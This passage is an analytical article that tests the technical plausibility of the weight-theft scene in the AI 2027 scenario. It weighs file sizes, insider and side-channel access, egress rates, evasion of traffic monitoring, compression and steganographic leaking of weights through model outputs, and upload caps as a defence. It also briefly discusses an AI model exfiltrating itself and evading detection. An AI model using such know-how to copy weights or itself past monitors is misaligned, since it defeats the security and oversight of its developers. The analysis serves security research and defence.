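# Could frontier AI model weights be stolen within hours? The technical plausibility of theft scenes in AI scenarios

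## The theft scene in AI 2027 and what it claims

Model weight theft means copying a trained AI model out of the organization that built it without authorization. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on other machines without the developer's permission or safeguards. The developer still has the original and may not notice the theft.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed published scene of such a theft. Its five authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as they move toward AI systems that outdo people at every task. In the story's February 2027, Chinese intelligence copies OpenBrain's best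 model, Agent-2, out of its datacenter in under two hours. The scenario gives numbers for nearly every step of the operation, so readers can check it.

### The file and the machines that hold it

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the calculation gives good answers. Engineers store the weights like any other data. A saved copy of all the weights at one moment is called a checkpoint. Its size depends on the number of weights and their precision, which is the number of bits used to store each one. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, a trillion weights take up about one terabyte (TB), which is a thousand gigabytes (GB).

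To run a model, a company loads copies of the weights onto inference servers, the machines that produce the model's answers. A busy model is therefore stored in many places, and a thief might target any of them. A thief outside the building has to send the copy out over the network. Egress is traffic that leaves a datacenter or server, and exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of data out of an organization. Network equipment makers usually measure speed in bits per second, while file sizes are given in bytes of eight bits each, so an 8 Gb/s line moves 1 GB/s.

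In AI 2027, stolen weights are valuable mainly because they speed up AI research. The scenario measures this with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Agent-1, the model OpenBrain uses early in 2026, has about that multiplier, and AI 2027 estimates that China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% by stealing the weights. Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and trails by about six months. Copying the finished model spares it from trying to match OpenBrain's spending on computing, which is $40 billion in 2026 alone.

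The stolen weights have limited value. The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, which AI 2027 treats as about half of all AI progress, and running the stolen model requires chips. The stolen copy also becomes outdated, because OpenBrain keeps training Agent-2 and updates the weights every day.

A spy could instead steal the company's algorithmic secrets, which are far easier to carry than the weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on security, treats the most important recent insights as a few kilobytes of plain text that an employee could probably reproduce from memory. It compares stealing 1 KB of secrets with stealing 2 TB of weights a month and calls the difference a factor of around a million, though by those figures it is two billion. Nobody can memorize a checkpoint, so the size of the file is itself a defense that the thieves in the scene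 have to get around.

### February 2027

In AI 2027, Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, routinely stealing algorithmic secrets and occasionally code. By mid-2026, the Chinese side believes it could steal the weights too, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, which OpenBrain might by then have put out of reach. They decide to wait, then order the theft of Agent-2 in early 2027, when they recognize how important it is.

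A technical box in the current text of AI 2027 explains how the theft works. The theft begins with an insider who has administrator credentials and may be helping willingly, under pressure, or unknowingly. These credentials give the thieves administrator access to several servers that run copies of Agent-2. The servers are Nvidia GB300 NVL72 systems, each a full rack of AI chips.

Those powers do not yet give the thieves access to the model. Agent-2 runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated within the real one, and OpenBrain protects it with confidential computing, an Nvidia hardware feature that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's administrator. So the thieves need the encryption keys. They get them through a microarchitectural side channel, which means they infer the keys from traces the processor leaves as it runs, such as small differences in timing, without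 having permission to read the keys. With the keys, they can intercept the weights when the virtual machine receives them, either at setup or during an update. The thieves start a routine update or wait for one.

The thieves then copy the weights from about 25 servers, each of which leaks about 4% of the checkpoint, or roughly 100 GB of a roughly 3 TB total. AI 2027 puts the egress capacity of the entire datacenter in the range of 100 GB/s, and the thieves hold each server below about 1 GB/s to avoid a large spike in traffic. At that speed, each piece leaves the datacenter in a couple of minutes. The data then travel to China over several parallel routes that disguise the addresses involved, and the thieves decrypt them there. The whole theft takes under two hours, from the first compromised server to the last byte.

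The two-hour timeline is arithmetically possible. A 100 GB piece takes 100 seconds to send at 1 GB/s. If all 25 servers send at the same time, the whole checkpoint transfers in about two minutes, but the combined flow is 25 GB/s, a quarter of the datacenter's outgoing capacity, and it is hard to see how that avoids a spike in traffic. If the servers take turns, the flow stays near 1% of capacity and the transfer takes 40 to 50 minutes. AI 2027 does not specify which method is used, but either leaves more than an hour for breaking into the servers and getting the keys.

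AI 2027 applies the two-hour figure only to the active part of the operation. The figure excludes the years of infiltration, the time it took to find a working side channel in Nvidia's hardware, and the work after the theft, when DeepCent is still scrambling to get Agent-2 running efficiently. Two hours may also be too short to include the wait for an update. If the servers follow the daily schedule on which OpenBrain updates the weights, the thieves could wait most of a day unless they time the break-in well or trigger the update themselves.

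### What the authors changed

The box was revised some time after 27 July 2025, when AI 2027 still had an earlier account of the theft. Both versions include the insider, the 25 servers, the 100 GB pieces, the 1 GB/s limit and the two hours. The explanation of how the thieves get past the encryption is new in the revised version.

| | Earlier account | Current account |
|---|---|---|
| What the insider's credentials open | The servers and the protected virtual machines on them | The servers |
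| How the thieves get the keys | They already control the machine that holds them | A microarchitectural side channel |
| When the weights leave | When the thieves start a transfer | During the setup or an update of the virtual machine |
| Size of the checkpoint | About 2.5 TB, for 5 trillion weights at half precision | About 3 TB, with no count of weights |
| Time for each piece | Under 5 minutes | A couple of minutes |

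The main text of the passage doesn't explain the revision, but comparing the two versions suggests a reason. In the earlier version, an administrator's permissions included control of the confidential virtual machine. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by letting someone administer a server without being able to read what runs on it. The earlier scene in effect assumed that the protection didn't work against administrators. The current version treats the protection as a real obstacle and describes a way around it.

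This makes the scene more coherent, but it also makes the theft harder. An insider with the right password is no longer enough, because the thieves also need a usable flaw in the hardware and must be present when the weights are loaded.

The old figures for the file were also inconsistent. Half precision means 16 bits, or two bytes, for each weight, so 5 trillion weights would take up 10 TB, four times the stated size. A 2.5 TB file could hold that many weights only at 4 bits each. The current text avoids this problem by dropping the count, but it still has a small mismatch, since 25 pieces of 100 GB make 2.5 TB while 4% of 3 TB is 120 GB. This mismatch is probably left over from the earlier version. AI 2027 marks all of these numbers as approximate, and the difference doesn't affect the plot.

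### Did anyone notice?

The main story and the box of detail do not clearly agree on whether OpenBrain detects the theft. In the main story, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an anomalous transfer early one morning and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable. In the box, the thieves evade live monitoring by either disguising the transfers and splitting them into pieces or switching the monitoring off. In a third version, Dean expects the American government to find out within a month.

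These accounts can all be true only if "live monitoring" means the systems that could interrupt a transfer under way, and the Agent-1 monitor is a separate system that examines traffic records and raises its alarm late. In that case, the thieves defeat the live monitoring, and the Agent-1 monitor detects the theft too late to save the weights. This is believable because a piece takes two minutes to leave and the alarm has to pass through a company's leadership, so people could learn of the theft the same morning and still be far too late to prevent it. The month in the supplement could then be a cautious upper bound, or the time it takes to be sure who did it.

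The reading is harder to sustain if the thieves have switched off monitoring altogether, because a well-run security team would treat a monitor that suddenly goes silent as a warning. AI 2027 is also unclear about how quiet the operation is meant to be. It describes a set of "smash and grab" thefts, fast and non-covert, but a few lines later the thieves slow down and split up the traffic to avoid attention, which they would not need to do if they did not mind being noticed.

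The plot of AI 2027 depends on OpenBrain detecting the theft but failing to prevent it. China's leaders assume in 2026 that OpenBrain will discover the theft, so they think they have one chance. The discovery also leads the White House to add military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the President to authorize cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. Since the story assumes that monitoring detects the transfer, the claim to test is that it fails to stop the transfer in time.

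### Five claims

Taken apart, the scene rests on five claims about the world.

1. The file is small enough. A checkpoint of the best model in early 2027 takes about 3 TB, in a form that still works after the theft.
2. The network can carry it. The datacenter can send out around 100 GB/s, and nothing prevents 25 servers from sending up to 1 GB/s each to addresses outside.
3. Monitoring does not stop it. Either no alarm sounds during the transfer, or nobody cuts the connection before the last piece has left.
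4. The insider's access suffices. Administrator credentials, together with a side channel, give the thieves both the weights and the keys to decrypt them.
5. The thief can use the result. DeepCent can get Agent-2 running on the chips it has, soon enough for the model to be worth the trouble.

The scene as written needs all five. Some are more open to objection than others, and they also affect each other. For example, a larger file takes longer to send, which gives the monitoring more time to work. An insider with wider powers might be able to turn some of the monitoring off.

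It would be unfair to hold AI 2027 to every number in the scene. The scenario warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and the theft happens soon after that date. Lifland said on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that to write a concrete story he and his co-authors had to fill in details that they thought individually unlikely. His example was the goals that the AI systems develop, where he recalled giving the story's version a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He was not talking about the theft, but the same allowance seems right for it. It is very improbable that exactly 25 servers would each leak exactly 4% of a checkpoint, so a more useful test is whether some operation of roughly this design and speed could work against a competent defender.

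Other scenes in the same body of work are less specific. The tabletop exercise that the AI 2027 team runs for researchers and officials opens in April 2027 with China already in possession of the weights, and does not give the size or duration of the theft. The thief can also be the model itself. Dean defines self-exfiltration as an AI copying itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers intended it to stay, and OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to break into other servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. Such an AI would not need to recruit an employee, since it already works inside the company, but it would still have to move the same file of several terabytes across the same network past the same monitors, and suitable chips would have to be waiting at the other end. It would also need access to the file, because running on a server does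 not automatically give a model permission to read the file it runs from. In the story, Agent-4, the model that turns against OpenBrain, does not try to leave because it expects to gain more by staying.

### RAND's security levels and the two-month test

*AI 2027* rates the defender's security on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, the American research organization. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it must withstand. Dean summarizes them as follows.

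| Level | Attacker it must withstand | Budget | Time | People and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days | No infrastructure or access beforehand |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on untargeted or low-priority attacks | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Own equipment, no access to the organization |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months | About 10 professionals; major infrastructure or insider access |
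| SL4 | Standard operations by intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Up to $10 million | About a year | About 100 people with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 people, infrastructure built up over decades |

The step from SL4 to SL5 is large. More than 100 operations of the kind that SL4 is meant to stop take place worldwide each year. SL5 is meant to stop operations against the few targets that a leading state wants most, on which it will spend a hundred times as much.

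OpenBrain is at SL2 in early 2026 and reaches SL3 by the middle of that year. That level prepares it for criminals and an angry employee, but the attacker who comes for its most valuable asset is a state with years of infiltration behind it and orders from the top. On RAND's scale, that attacker belongs in the fourth or fifth category, more likely the fifth. If the reader accepts both ratings, the theft's success needs no special explanation. But the ratings are the scenario's assumptions, and they don't show that the particular route in the scene would work.

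For the scenario, Dean makes RAND's scale more testable. He separates the protection of weights from the protection of algorithmic secrets, and he adds a probability and a deadline. For example, a company has weights security level 3 (WSL3) if it would have a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the third kind from stealing a frontier model's weights in under two months. The other four levels follow the same pattern. A company that falls short of WSL4 might therefore still defeat an ordinary state operation most of the time.

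Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2 as of December 2024, largely because he assumed that around 1,000 employees at such a company worked with the weights in their daily research. He thought Google might be at WSL3. These were his own estimates, and they are now almost two years old. In the story, OpenBrain moves up to WSL4 in response to the theft, and a top-priority effort backed by the government then needs about 12 months to get from WSL3 to WSL5. By Dean's definitions, WSL4 would not reliably stop the same theft from happening again if it was a top-priority operation, because WSL4 only means protection against a state's ordinary operations.

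The two-month deadline also gives the thief about 720 times as long as the two hours in the story. Moving 3 TB in two hours requires an average of about 0.4 GB/s, even if breaking in takes no time. Moving it in sixty days requires about 0.6 MB/s, which an ordinary home internet connection can manage. A laboratory that blocked transfers as fast as the one in *AI 2027* would prevent that theft but could still lose its weights to a slower thief. That thief would have to stay hidden for weeks, though, and if the model changed every day, the copy would be out of date before it was complete. Dean adds that the required rate depends on the size of the model, which he expects to grow until early 2027 and then shrink.

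## How large the stolen file would be

The size of a checkpoint follows from a simple formula:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually call the weights parameters when they count them, so a model with 1 trillion parameters has 1 trillion weights.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| 6 trillion | 12 TB | 6 TB | 3 TB |

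The 3 TB that the thieves take in AI 2027 could therefore be a model of 1.5 trillion parameters at 16 bits, 3 trillion at 8 bits or 6 trillion at 4 bits. Developers commonly train at a higher precision and then round the weights to fewer bits (quantization) before deploying the model, because a smaller copy needs fewer chips and answers faster. The thieves copy from inference servers, so they get the weights at whatever precision OpenBrain uses there.

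### What the thief can leave behind

Training a model takes far more storage than running it because the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, keeps extra records for every weight. Adam, the most widely used family of optimizers, tracks two running averages per weight, typically at 32 bits each, and engineers often keep a 32-bit master copy of the weight as well. Together, these add 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB for a model with 1 trillion parameters, whose 16-bit weights take up only 2 TB. A laboratory needs these records to resume an interrupted training run exactly where it stopped. A thief doesn't need them to run the model, which only requires passing an input through the finished weights. Nor does a thief need the training data, since whatever the model learned from it is already in the weights.

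The thief also needs a description of how the weights fit together and the table that converts text into numbers for the model, but these files are tiny compared with the weights. If the design is new and secret, reconstructing it could take substantial work, but in the scenario Chinese spies have been stealing OpenBrain's code for some time.

Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, show that the weights are enough to run a model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted the same day that seven providers were already offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, though some of them may have had the files early. Moonshot also published a detailed technical report with the weights, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's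 First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and a thief might not have such a report. Still, the providers did not need the optimizer's records or the training data.

### Three terabytes or nine

The security supplement to AI 2027 gives a much larger file size than the scene does. Dean lists the size of a frontier model at 8 bits per parameter for six dates. The last column below shows his figures converted to 4 bits.

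| Date | Size at 8 bits | Same model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 TB or 2 TB | 0.5 TB or 1 TB |
| December 2025 | 4 TB | 2 TB |
| December 2026 | 8 TB | 4 TB |
| April 2027 | 10 TB | 5 TB |
| August 2027 | 8 TB | 4 TB |
| December 2027 | 5 TB | 2.5 TB |

The first row has two values because Dean published two versions of the table with different figures. Until early 2027, models grow at roughly the past rate, though a little more slowly because companies are putting more of their effort into the later stages of training. Models then shrink because, in the scenario, automated research finds ways to get the same ability from fewer weights.

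The theft takes place in February 2027, halfway between the third and fourth dates, and linear interpolation between their estimates gives about 9 TB, three times the size in the scene. Lower precision explains only part of the gap. The same model would still take up 4.5 TB at 4 bits per weight, and OpenBrain would have to use fewer than 3 bits per weight to reach 3 TB. Agent-2 may be smaller than the frontier model Dean had in mind, or perhaps nobody reconciled the two documents. With a 9 TB file, each of the 25 servers would have to leak 360 GB, and the transfer would take three times as long at the same speed.

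### Model sizes in 2026

Kimi K3 is the best public check on these figures, because anyone can look at the file. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a quantized format. Willison puts the download at 1.56 TB, which is about 4.5 bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would take 5.6 TB.

Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, a network with many specialized blocks that uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It has 896 such blocks and selects 16 at a time, so only 104 billion parameters, about 4% of the total, are active for a given token. This reduces the computation needed to run the model, but a thief would still need the whole file because the next token may use different blocks.

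*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, places Kimi K3 just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, two leading closed models of mid-2026, on many benchmarks. The next largest open model in the article's chart, from DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters. So by the summer of 2026, the file for a model close to the frontier was about half the size of Agent-2's in AI 2027.

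Evidence about closed models is thinner. Elon Musk has said that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters each and that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion. Nobody outside the company can check this, but if he is right, Grok 5 would take up 3 TB at 4 bits and 6 TB at 8 bits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments among the company's security controls, and mentions "multi-terabyte model weights" when explaining why. Because Anthropic is describing what it protects, this is good evidence that at least some frontier checkpoints exceed a terabyte or two. But the passage doesn't give a model, size or precision, and "multi-terabyte" could mean 3 TB or 9 TB.

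Growth in model size since 2025 gives another rough check. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) had 1 trillion parameters when it was released in July 2025, so the company's largest model grew 2.8-fold in a year. Seven more months at that pace would bring it to about 5 trillion parameters in February 2027, or 2.8 TB at Kimi K3's precision. Two models from one company are a weak basis for a trend, and the near match with the scene is partly luck. Still, 3 TB looks like a reasonable size for a frontier model served at about 4 bits per parameter in early 2027, and about 6 TB for one served at 8 bits. The supplement's 8 to 10 TB is higher than the public evidence supports, though a laboratory could have a larger model that it hasn't described.

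### Compressing the weights before stealing them

A thief could also compress the file before sending it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far this could go. Companies compress models to run them cheaply, so the compressed copy has to be fast and ready to use immediately. According to the paper, this has limited good results to about fourfold compression. A thief only needs a file with enough information to rebuild a useful model later, and can use a lot of computing power to rebuild it.

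The method replaces groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns, so the file mostly records which pattern goes where. The rebuilt model has errors, and further training on ordinary text repairs part of the damage. Brown and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

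| Model | Original score (16 bits) | Mildest compression | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5 | 55.5 (2.03 bits) | 54.9 (1.15 bits) | 48.4 (0.58 bits) |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.5 | 65.5 (3.01 bits) | 61.2 (2.26 bits) | 48.5 (1.52 bits) |

The best-known result is the middle one for the smaller model. It went from 16 bits to 1.15, a compression of about 14-fold, and lost 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. The paper describes this as 16-fold compression with a 1.6% loss. The result is still impressive, since an existing method, AQLM, left the model no better than guessing at the same size. But the rebuilt model was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its error (log loss) was 3.69, against 3.28 for the original, which means about 50% more uncertainty about each next token.

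Brown and colleagues repaired the smaller model by training it on 1 billion tokens from public datasets, roughly 0.01% of the 7 trillion used to train the original. A network with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the repaired model's ability came from the compressed file and was not simply learned afresh.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits, about half of its margin over guessing. It scored below the uncompressed Qwen2-1.5B, and even below the version of Qwen2-1.5B compressed to 1.15 bits, which is about a sixth of the size. A thief choosing between the two models would have done better to steal the small one. The method still beat AQLM by a wide margin at 1.52 bits, but their scores were nearly equal at the two milder compression levels. One likely reason for the weak result is that Brown and colleagues retrained the larger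 model on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller one got. More retraining might close much of the gap, but they did not test this.

### From months to days

Brown and colleagues then estimated what compression does to the duration of a theft. Their thief works very differently from the one in AI 2027. The defender limits outgoing traffic to what customers need and checks that all of it looks like normal output, which rules out a bulk transfer. The thief has to hide pieces of the weights inside the model's answers to accounts that the thief controls. The number of days this takes is

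T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the original size of the model, c the fraction left after compression, E the data each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

The paper assumes a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each (3.6 TB in total), compressed to 1/32 of that size. At the upper end of the paper's other assumptions, with 200,000 accounts and a tenth of the output available for hiding data, the formula gives the following times.

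| What the average user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | About 16 years | About 6 months |
| The text and 1 image | About 4 months | Under 4 days |
| The text, 1 image and 30 minutes of speech | About 6 days | Under 5 hours |

The second row fits the paper's statement that compression cuts the theft from months to days, but the time also depends heavily on the service. Adding one image a day to the text speeds up the theft about 50-fold, more than compression does, and adding half an hour of speech speeds it up another 20-fold. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such factors have large effects. They also assume a fixed 0.1% chance of detection per day, however active the thief is. At that rate, a thief who needs four months without compression would escape detection almost nine times out of ten. Compression matters far more for the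 text service, where it raises the chance of success from well under 1% to about 83%.

The factor of 32 leaves only half a bit per weight. That is more compression than any of the tests tried, and even the smaller model lost 8 points at the strongest level tested. With the better-supported factor of 14, compression would still cut the theft in the second row from months to eight or nine days.

### How far the result carries

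The result may not carry over to a frontier model. Brown and colleagues measure their compression against 16-bit originals, but a company may already serve its model in a smaller form, and they note that twofold or even fourfold compression is common. Kimi K3 starts at about 4.5 bits per parameter, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would shrink it fourfold, from 1.56 TB to 0.4 TB. If Agent-2's 3 TB are 6 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, the same compression would leave almost 0.9 TB. Such reductions would still help a thief, but they are much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

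Both tested models are also tiny compared with Kimi K3, which has 400 times as many parameters as the larger one. The paper argues that size helps the thief, because larger models seem easier to compress. It suggests that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3-70B could shrink 160-fold to 0.1 bits per weight and fit in less than 1 GB. This estimate is based on the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt weights, which stayed very low. Brown and colleagues did not have the resources to run full tests on the Llama models, so nobody knows whether the rebuilt model could do anything useful. The low error can also mislead, because larger networks tend to have smaller individual weights, which give smaller squared errors even when the rebuilt values are proportionally just as far off. The only direct comparison of abilities, between the two Qwen2 models, suggests the opposite of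 the paper's claim about size, although the unequal retraining makes it hard to interpret.

Compressing the weights also means processing trillions of them on the compromised servers before any are sent out. The paper's estimate leaves out both the time this takes and the risk that the defender notices the extra load. Compression is even harder in the AI 2027 scene, where the thieves send the weights to China encrypted and decrypt them there. Properly encrypted data looks random, so it can't be compressed. To get a smaller file, the thieves would first have to decrypt the weights on OpenBrain's machines.

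Defenders can do a little to keep the file large. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to make its weights harder to compress, which raised the thief's cost by 3 to 10%. They also examined an idea from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which the defender regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's behavior, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. This might also hinder a thief who takes 4% from each of 25 servers, if every server held a different arrangement. The researchers showed that a thief could undo the rearrangement for a single layer fairly easily, but recovering a whole model that way proved much harder. They prefer a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was in use, which would help trace a stolen model but not stop the theft. The watermark survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying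 to remove it.

### How much damage a thief would accept

How far a thief could usefully shrink the file depends on what models the thief could have without stealing. DeepCent already has its own models, which Dean estimates speed up its research by a factor of 1.5 in December 2026. The intact Agent-2 triples the pace of research. DeepCent would gain nothing from a copy so damaged that it managed only 1.5, however small the file. Outside the story, a stolen copy would likewise have to be better than models like Kimi K3, which anyone can download for free.

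MMLU is a poor guide to that limit. Its questions need only single answers, while AI research involves long chains of steps in which small losses add up. Suppose compression lowers a model's success rate on each step from 99.9% to 99.5%. On a 100-step task where every step must succeed, the overall success rate falls from about 90% to about 61%. A loss that hardly shows on a multiple-choice test could therefore remove much of the stolen model's value. However, a state could pay for retraining on far more than 1 billion tokens, and it could train the rebuilt model on research tasks in particular.

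A careful thief would probably settle for mild compression. Going from 4 bits to 2 would halve the file, but while the smaller Qwen2 model lost only one point at about 2 bits, the larger one lost nine at a similar level. For the theft in AI 2027, even mild compression may not be worthwhile, since the uncompressed transfer takes under an hour at the speeds in the scene and compressing trillions of weights on the spot could take more time than it saves. Compression helps most when the thief has to take the file out slowly, over days or months.

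## How fast the data could leave, and what limits on outgoing traffic change

Transfer time is the file size divided by the transfer rate. The table compares the 3 TB file in AI 2027 with the 8 TB that Dean expects for a frontier model in December 2026, two months before the scenario's theft.

| How the thieves send the file | Total flow | Share of 100 GB/s | Time for 3 TB | Time for 8 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
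| All 25 servers at once, 1 GB/s each | 25 GB/s | 25% | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| One server at a time, 1 GB/s | 1 GB/s | 1% | 50 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Evenly over two hours | 0.42 GB/s (3 TB) or 1.1 GB/s (8 TB) | 0.4% or 1.1% | 2 hours | 2 hours |

The slowest version, an even flow over two hours, looks modest because each server sends only 17 MB/s for a 3 TB file, or 44 MB/s for an 8 TB one. But the thieves also have to break in and get the keys within those two hours. If that takes an hour, the combined rate has to double, to 0.83 GB/s for 3 TB and 2.2 GB/s for 8 TB. Sending the 8 TB file from one server at a time at 1 GB/s would take more than two hours, even without the break-in. The theft is still possible, but a larger file is harder to send unnoticed.

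### The 100 GB/s connection

AI 2027 gives the whole datacenter an outgoing capacity of 100 GB/s, or 800 Gb/s. Manufacturers already sell network switches with single ports that fast, so a large datacenter could easily have this much capacity, or several times more. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a small experiment on two AI servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, joined by a 100 Gb/s link. Eight such links would match the scenario's figure, but this one did not lead to the internet, so it shows only that the hardware is ordinary. The scenario's figure is a plausible guess, and perhaps a low one for a company that spreads its work over several sites.

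If the datacenter's capacity were 100 gigabits (not gigabytes) per second, it could send only 12.5 GB/s, half of what the 25 servers would need at full speed. The slow version would still fit, using about 3% of capacity.

The data also have to pass through machines outside the datacenter, and a route is only as fast as its slowest link. A server with a 1 Gb/s connection can pass on at most 0.125 GB/s, so the thieves would need at least four such routes to move 3 TB in two hours, and 200 to move it in two minutes. An intelligence service could easily arrange a handful of routes, but running 200 at full speed would be a much larger undertaking.

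However, these outside links matter less than they seem to, because the two hours in AI 2027 end when the last of the weights have left. The thieves could leave the pieces on machines outside OpenBrain's control and move them to China over the following days, when OpenBrain could no longer save the weights by cutting its own connection.

### What a datacenter normally sends

A datacenter may use very little of its network capacity, so comparing a transfer with that capacity is a poor way to judge whether the transfer would stand out. A company that sells answers in text ordinarily sends out surprisingly little data.

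Public figures allow a rough estimate of how much text a datacenter produces each day. In July 2025, Google was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month. Most tokens are input, such as documents users give a model. If a tenth were output, at two bytes per token, Google's models produced about 200 TB a month, or 7 TB a day. Split among ten datacenters, that is 0.7 TB a day each. The tenth and the ten datacenters are both guesses. Allowing for that and for the rapid growth in use since then, 1 to 10 TB of text per datacenter per day is a reasonable range for 2026.

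That is a flow of 12 to 116 MB/s. Stealing 3 TB over two hours would take about 4 to 36 times that rate, and stealing 8 TB about 10 to 96 times. The two-minute version would take 200 to 2,000 times the normal flow of text. So a transfer that uses 0.4% of the capacity can still be many times larger than everything the datacenter sends its customers.

The contrast is sharper for a single server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 AI chips running DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, can produce about 1.4 MB/s of text. The servers in AI 2027 also have 72 chips each, and the thieves draw up to 1 GB/s from each server, about 700 times as much. Even in the slow version, each server sends 12 times its normal maximum. Agent-2 is probably several times larger than DeepSeek-R1 and would produce text more slowly on the same chips, which widens the gap.

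By the same estimate, 1 to 10 TB a day could be much too low for the largest sites. A thousand such servers running at full capacity would produce 1.4 GB/s, or about 120 TB a day, and a slow theft would be less than a third of that. Real output should be well below this ceiling, because demand varies and much of what a model generates is reasoning that the customer never receives. Still, the baseline is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

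Transfers of several terabytes are routine on a network like the one in AI 2027. By March 2027 in the scenario, three datacenters full of Agent-2 copies produce training data, and two others use it to update the weights. If the updating sites send a new checkpoint to all three every day, about 9 TB leaves those sites daily, and large amounts of training data travel the other way. Backups, logs and research files add to the traffic.

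Training a single model across sites would produce far more traffic than any of this. In the usual method, copies of the model train on different data and exchange their proposed changes to the weights after every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take about 1.3 TB. At one step every ten seconds, these exchanges alone would exceed AI 2027's 100 GB/s. Methods that synchronize less often need much less traffic. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, one such method cut the traffic between two servers from over 10 TB to about 100 GB.

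All this traffic gives the thieves some cover, though less than its volume suggests. They take the weights from servers that run Agent-2, at sites that receive the weights but have no reason to send them out. These servers also have no outside customers, because OpenBrain has not released Agent-2 to the public. Checkpoints normally travel between a few known addresses, so a monitor can use the addresses to distinguish those transfers from a theft.

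### A cap that does not have to recognize the theft

A limit on outgoing traffic slows a theft even if defenders can't tell it from ordinary traffic. If a connection can carry only 100 GB a day, sending out 3 TB takes at least 30 days.

A cap on outgoing traffic has to cover the whole site, because many servers can send data at once. Suppose a company limited each server to 1 MB/s, the threshold that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose for traffic between their test machines. One server would take 35 days to send out 3 TB, but 25 servers would take only 33 hours, and 10,000 would take five minutes.

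AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worked out the idea in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He asked how much data a company's best model would have to send out over its entire life. If the total were smaller than the model's weights, the company could cap outgoing data below the size of the weights and still serve its customers. With that cap, even a thief who controlled every server in the datacenter couldn't get the whole model out over the network.

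Greenblatt's case for this begins with Chinchilla scaling, a rule for efficient training under which a model learns from about 20 tokens per parameter. He expected the best model to process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly fewer than in training. A company that expected more use would do better to spend more on training a stronger model. Most of the tokens in use are also prompts, which don't need to leave the datacenter. So the number of tokens a model writes might be about as large as its number of parameters. He acknowledged that this ratio was the main uncertainty, and that cheaper models, which companies build for heavy use, would write far more.

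He imagined a GPT-6 that takes up 100 TB and writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. If compression could reduce each token to 0.1 bits, the books would take up 10 TB in total, a tenth of the model's size. He later checked the number of tokens by extrapolating from a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated 100 billion words a day, and got a similar order of magnitude.

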